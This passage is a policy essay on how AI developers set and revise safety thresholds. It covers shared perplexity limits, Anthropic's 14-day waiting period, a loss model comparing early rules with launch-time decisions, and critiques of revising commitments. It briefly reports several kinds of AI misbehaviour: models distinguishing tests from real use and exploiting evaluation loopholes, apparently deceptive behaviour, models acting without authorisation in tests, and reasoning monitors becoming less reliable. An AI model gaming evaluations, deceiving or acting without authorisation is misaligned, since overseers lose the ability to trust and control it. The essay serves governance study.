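A company loses less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose that $16 million of the $20 million the invented company loses each week comes from customers who switch to competitors. If the same red line bound those competitors, the company would lose only $4 million a week, or $48 million over 12 weeks. Amending the line would cost it $60 million, so it would keep the line even if only a board vote protected it.

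OpenAI proposed shared limits in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures, though they would help competitors see where the company stood. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to pass it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less reliable, so the milestone for passing the limit might be a successor to them.

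A numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation than "able to guide a novice", provided everyone measures it the same way. Such a limit could be set on log-perplexity, the average error in prediction. Pachocki expects major new capabilities when it reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.69 is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

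Companies' scores against a common training limit are not currently comparable. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its error per token. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total error of 2, a company that splits the word into two tokens reports 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into four reports 0.5. Measuring error per character would remove this difference. Otherwise, a company close to the limit could move away from it by changing how it divides words.

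Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses Pachocki acknowledged, including that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without changing its score. Mowshowitz noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress in between. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measures, but had not said which.

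He also left the milestone open. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify who would verify it. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded on the idea. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, and thought the limits could change as safeguards improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

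A shared limit would stop one company from amending it alone, but the companies could still amend it together. All of them would gain from a looser limit, much as all the large accounting firms gained from defeating the SEC's proposal in 2000. If the staff of every company have similar commercial reasons to think monitoring is now good enough, their agreement would be weak evidence that it is.

### Waiting periods

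Amodei published a different proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve later models. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such speed limits as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and controls on the overall pace of AI.

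Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, and may lengthen it later. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

A waiting period has a clear advantage over the thresholds in safety frameworks because nobody has to decide how dangerous the model is. Two honest evaluators with the company's records could agree on whether 14 days had passed. They might still disagree about which research is exempt, since a better method for training a model to follow instructions could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research is exempt and that outsiders can't see whether it follows the rule. An evaluator with full access to the company's computer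 logs could check both the exemptions and the company's compliance.

A rule this simple would make a company wait just as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, and would let it use the dangerous one on day 15. The total delay would also be short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks.

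Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, whereas Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The delays are small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but this explanation for them is convincing.

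Anthropic can probably keep its 14-day rule because the company gives up so little by following it. For the same reason, the rule provides little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a longer wait. The company can also end the experiment at any time. Amodei hopes to make these voluntary steps more formal, and OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) calls for mandatory national requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

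Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. A single state could then tighten the rules, but loosening the federal minimum would require a vote in Congress. Members of Congress don't have a model waiting for release, which removes one source of bias, but companies that do can still lobby them, as the accounting firms did.

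## What does it cost to fix a threshold before the risk is understood?

Anything that makes a red line harder to amend also makes mistakes in it harder to correct. If a company gives trustees a veto over amendments, the trustees can block the repair of a badly placed threshold as easily as the removal of a good one. Premise 5 is that the benefits of deciding early outweigh this drawback.

### Early ignorance and later bias

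Suppose there is a correct threshold and the company in the invented case wants to set its own as close to it as possible. The company might measure danger by how much its model raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task. If the model becomes dangerous at a rise of 30 percentage points, a threshold of 40 is 10 points too lax and a threshold of 20 is 10 points too strict. Let the loss be the square of the error, so an error of 10 points gives a loss of 100 and an error of 5 points gives a loss of 25.

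Someone who sets the threshold two years ahead knows little about the risk, but we assume for now that she is as likely to be too strict as too lax. If loss is the square of the error, and her typical error (strictly, the root mean square) is s₀, her average loss is s₀². Someone who decides at launch has more evidence, so his honest errors have a smaller typical size, s₁, but he also leans towards launching by an amount b. Squaring his total error gives b², the square of the honest error, and a cross term that averages zero because his honest errors balance out. His average loss is therefore b² + s₁².

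The early rule does better when its loss is the smaller of the two, which means when

b² > s₀² − s₁²

The right-hand side is the value of what the company would learn by waiting.

| | Typical error two years ahead (s₀) | Typical honest error at launch (s₁) | Bias at launch (b) | Loss from the early rule | Loss from deciding at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly well understood risk | 10 | 6 | 9 | 100 | 117 |
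| Poorly understood risk | 20 | 6 | 9 | 400 | 117 |

For the better understood risk, the early rule is preferable if the bias exceeds 8 points, which it does. For the less understood risk, the bias would have to exceed about 19 points.

The formula leaves out any bias the early drafter may have, whose square would add to the rule's squared error. If she leans towards launching by 5 points, the early rule's squared error in the first case is 125, which is larger than the later decision's. Squared error also counts a threshold that is too lax the same as one that is too strict by the same amount, although a catastrophe could do far more harm than a delay. And the formula assumes that the company measures the right thing and applies the rule as written. Nobody knows the size of b for any AI developer, and if the people deciding at launch knew it, they could subtract it.

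### A case for rules without bias

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) argues for rules even when policymakers have the right goals and know exactly what their actions will do. One of its examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this protection, so they build, and the government pays for defences it could have avoided by banning construction.

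In the invented case, promising customers a model in May has the same effect as the houses. If sales staff expect executives to judge each launch on its merits, they will promise dates, and by May breaking the promise will be expensive. Launching might then really be the best choice available, although the company would have been better off if nobody had named a date. A red line could have prevented this even if nobody had misread any evidence, but only if the sales staff believed that executives would not amend it.

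Kydland and Prescott also warned against acting on poor knowledge. They thought governments should not yet try to smooth out business cycles, because economists had no tested theory of them, and should instead rely on steady policies such as constant tax rates. It is hard to say how this applies to AI. A critic would say developers should not build systems they don't understand, and a developer might reply that nobody should restrict a technology because of risks they don't understand.

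### How much freedom to leave

A company can also choose something between a fixed rule and complete freedom. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a person who is tempted to overspend but will also learn something about how much she needs the money. They found that the best arrangement sets a minimum amount she must save. Under a condition that many common distributions of needs satisfy, it leaves her free to choose any amount above that minimum.

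Suppose her need for money now averages 1 and can't exceed 1.5, and that her β is 0.6, as in the earlier example. If her need turns out to be 0.9, she will want to spend what she would have approved in advance for a need of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). If her need is greater than 0.9, she will want to spend more than any real need could justify. Letting her do so gains nothing, so the minimum should prevent it.

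This suggests that a developer should fix a minimum set of safeguards that no honest reading of the evidence could justify weakening, and use judgement about what to add beyond it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly does this. GovAI notes that the company still commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic already had those protections in place, so the minimum required nothing new.

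The conflict between commitment and flexibility arises in this model because only the saver knows her need. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify that need, a contract could take it into account and remove the temptation altogether. Similarly, if an evaluator had full access to a developer's results, the developer could fix a red line early and lose less flexibility, because the rule could depend on new evidence that the evaluator had confirmed.

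In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a principal, such as an employer, does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to rely on the agent's reports, unless their interests conflict too much given how uncertain the principal is. Halac and Yared, who study governments prone to overspending, observe that a fiscal constitution can't provide for every shock, so some discretion may be best. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two results in the 2006 paper and showed that the best arrangement can include wasting money when the person's need is greatest, which is close to an escape clause with a penalty.

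### The grey zone

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that a company may learn little by waiting. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests don't show that the risk is high either. Its laboratory trial didn't settle the question, especially because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects developers to stay in it for a long time.

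A company that stops as soon as it enters the grey zone takes on all the disadvantages of stopping, while its evidence is too weak to persuade anyone else to stop. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a pause by one company at that point as a false alarm, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He now considers it a mistake to have imagined a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

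Governments face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

In the formula, though, the grey zone favours the early rule. If two years of research reduce the typical honest error only from 10 points to 9, a bias of about 4.4 points is enough for the early rule to do better. The bias may also be larger in the grey zone, since Hsee's experiments suggest that improper motives have more influence when evidence is ambiguous. A company that expects years of unclear results therefore has a good reason to decide now how it will respond to them.

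A company could set a different response for each strength of evidence. Affordable safeguards would become compulsory once the company could no longer show that the risk was low, and a halt would require stronger signs of danger. Anthropic did much the same with ASL-3 when it turned on the protections without knowing whether they were necessary. The drawback is that people who wanted a halt would have to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers had to on the night before Challenger's launch.

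### Safeguards that nobody could build in time

Karnofsky had helped promote the method behind Anthropic's requirement to protect its models from state-backed attackers. He thought the company could not meet that requirement in time without a long pause. The method based requirements on what would make the risk low, regardless of whether a company could achieve it. Karnofsky had assumed that companies would object to impossible demands, or that some demands would turn out to be possible.

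The requirement also did little to speed up the work. Staff had prepared for ASL-3 with urgency and focus, but the ASL-4 goals seemed daunting and abstract. Karnofsky thought staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. He concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner may go faster trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

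This is a strong objection to using a red line as a work plan, but a weaker one to using it as a condition for development or release. If nobody can protect the weights of a dangerous model, that is a reason to delay the model, and it doesn't show that the requirement was wrong. A company could keep the condition and publish achievable goals beside it. Karnofsky rejected this combination because staff need to know which of two incompatible plans should guide their work. He has a point that two plans could confuse staff, but executives could tell them to work towards this year's goals and still refuse to release a model until it met the harder condition.

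### Effort spent on the named safeguard

A threshold can also misdirect effort. As part of its work on ASL-3 security, Anthropic limited how quickly data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable use of effort, but worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He had similar doubts about making models very hard to misuse on a few topics, when the same effort might have made them moderately hard to misuse on many. He also warned that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

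The best remedy is to define the line by the outcome it is meant to prevent. In his 2024 template, Karnofsky described a model that could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This wording still applies when a particular test becomes useless, which can happen quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a score that was reassuring when the company chose it may mean little two years later.

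However, an outcome is harder to measure than a score, and "substantial chance" leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning. A company could reduce this problem by fixing the outcome as the threshold and ranking in advance the kinds of evidence it will accept. When researchers invented a better test, staff would have to decide how much weight to give it before seeing how the model performed on it. The same approach would help with safeguards. The company would commit to resisting a specified kind of attacker, and the security team could choose the measures.

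### Rivals and backlash

A company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful developers, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He says that today's AI industry doesn't fit the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. He also thinks that a leading company is more credible when it asks everyone to slow down.

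The best solution to this problem is a limit that also binds rivals. Until one exists, much depends on what a company does by default. GovAI explains that under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same safeguards if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing. But Anthropic admits that it often won't know, and then only the old default would keep the strict safeguards in place.

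Karnofsky also worries about backlash. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for a given cost to the business. He thinks an expensive rule that improves safety only slightly may turn people against safety policies in general. He predicts that a company with little interest in safety would abandon such a rule once it took effect, and that the public would find this reasonable. The history of the American deficit limits gives him some support, since Congress abandoned them once the automatic cuts became too painful.

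One way to avoid this is to start with a line that the company can defend to sceptics and tighten it while its models are still far below it. Outsiders have less reason to suspect a company that makes its rules stricter. But a lax first line protects nobody unless the company tightens it in time, and tightening becomes harder as a launch approaches. The company would therefore have to publish the dates of the stricter versions along with the first one.

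Nearly all this testimony about drawbacks comes from Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had reason to notice its faults. His complaints are more believable because they are specific and he admits his own mistakes. But he doesn't give figures for the effort wasted or the security work neglected, so it is hard to compare these drawbacks with the benefits he also describes.

### Which early thresholds were wrong?

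Showing that an early threshold was wrong requires knowing where it should have been. Usually the only evidence for that is the company's later opinion, which may be biased.

Anthropic's first threshold for self-replicating models is the clearest example of a line that was apparently too strict, because the company later concluded that the ability it had in mind didn't need ASL-3 protection. A more contentious case comes from *Retroactive if-then commitments*, which says that models have now shown, or nearly shown, the apparently deceptive behaviour that would have triggered a pause under a promise written in 2020. A developer could answer that people use such models every day without a catastrophe, but NASA's managers were reassured in the same way when shuttles landed safely with damaged tiles.

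There is less evidence of thresholds that were too lax. Critics say OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI would take effect far too late, but no model is publicly known to have reached it. Developers are also more likely to discover that a threshold is too strict, because it delays products and people complain, while a lax one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

Some thresholds probably covered the wrong risks. The incidents that led Anthropic and OpenAI to pause training in 2026 began with models acting without authorisation during tests, while the early thresholds mostly concerned what people might do with a released or stolen model. GovAI also found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had dropped, without explanation, nuclear and radiological risks and any mention of cyber operations, which had previously been under assessment. It suggested that Anthropic might have come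 to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within months, hacking by AI models had become one of the industry's main safety concerns. Nobody has shown that a hacking threshold in Anthropic's policy would have prevented any incident, but people with years of experience made this omission in a late revision, so waiting did not guarantee a better list of risks.

Early uncertainty may also explain part of Zhu's finding that developers mostly weaken their commitments. If a lax threshold is more dangerous than a strict one, an honest drafter will add a safety margin, which should grow with her uncertainty. If she sets the line one typical error below her best guess, the margin in the first case above is 10 points two years before launch and 6 at launch, so an unbiased reviser would loosen the threshold by 4 points on average. This explanation would fit a company that could show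 what it had learned and how much its uncertainty had fallen as a result. It doesn't explain why developers also weakened commitments about outside testing or disclosure.

### Releasing rough commitments and revising them

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that developers should publish imperfect commitments quickly and improve them with use. He compared these commitments to a minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release and learn from.

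Karnofsky contrasted AI with nuclear power, where regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. The possible harms from AI are much broader and less clearly defined. Nobody has statistics on weapons made with an AI model's help, or an established safety programme to copy. Developing mature methods could take decades, and some questions may have no well-grounded answer until dangerous systems already exist. He thought it unrealistic to delay AI for that long, and unattractive to let it continue unrestricted in the meantime. Rough commitments would at least give companies something to test.

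He therefore asked critics to focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they listed and eventually resolved the main open questions. A published list is useful because outsiders can check whether a revision responds to one of its questions. The number of revisions is much less informative, because Anthropic has revised its policy the most and its critics object to the direction of the changes.

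Habryka and Mowshowitz complain that a promise doesn't commit a company that can change it. This applies especially to an approach where everyone expects frequent revision, because a company can present any weakening as another improvement. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could not revise its policy whenever it liked, and notes that version 3.0 took a year of effort. He wants revision to be somewhat difficult, but he also wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that a loosened commitment is a bad sign.

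That would be sensible if impartial people were judging the merits. When the developer judges them, a presumption against loosening the threshold works like a Ulysses contract, because the developer must later meet a higher standard of proof to loosen it. How strong the presumption should be depends on how biased the developer is, and Karnofsky's own account of the pressure to find Anthropic's models harmless suggests the bias could be considerable.

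The comparison with products also fails because feedback on thresholds is lopsided. Customers complain about a bad product or stop buying it, whether it is too limited or too unreliable, but a company gets much more feedback about thresholds that are too strict than about ones that are too lax. A company that revises its thresholds in response to feedback will therefore tend to loosen them, even if everyone involved is honest. To correct for this, it would have to look deliberately for evidence that its thresholds were too lax, for example by investigating near misses and paying outsiders to find dangerous uses that its tests had missed.

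Fixed review dates could preserve much of what Karnofsky wants. In the second case in the table, the loss is 400 under the early rule and 117 for a decision at launch. Suppose the company instead publishes a provisional threshold and reviews it one year before the launch, when its typical honest error has fallen to 8 points and its bias is 4. The loss is 8² + 4², or 80, which is lower than either. After the review, the company could tighten the threshold at any time but could not loosen it until the next scheduled date.

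The numbers are invented, but a halfway review will often do better if a company learns most of what it needs early and its bias grows mainly as the launch approaches. It will do worse if the important evidence arrives only with the finished model, or if the company always has another launch a few months away. Developers now release models so often that the second problem may be the harder one. They could choose review dates years in advance and have an outside body write the questions for each review, so that the next product at least wouldn't determine the review's timing or scope.
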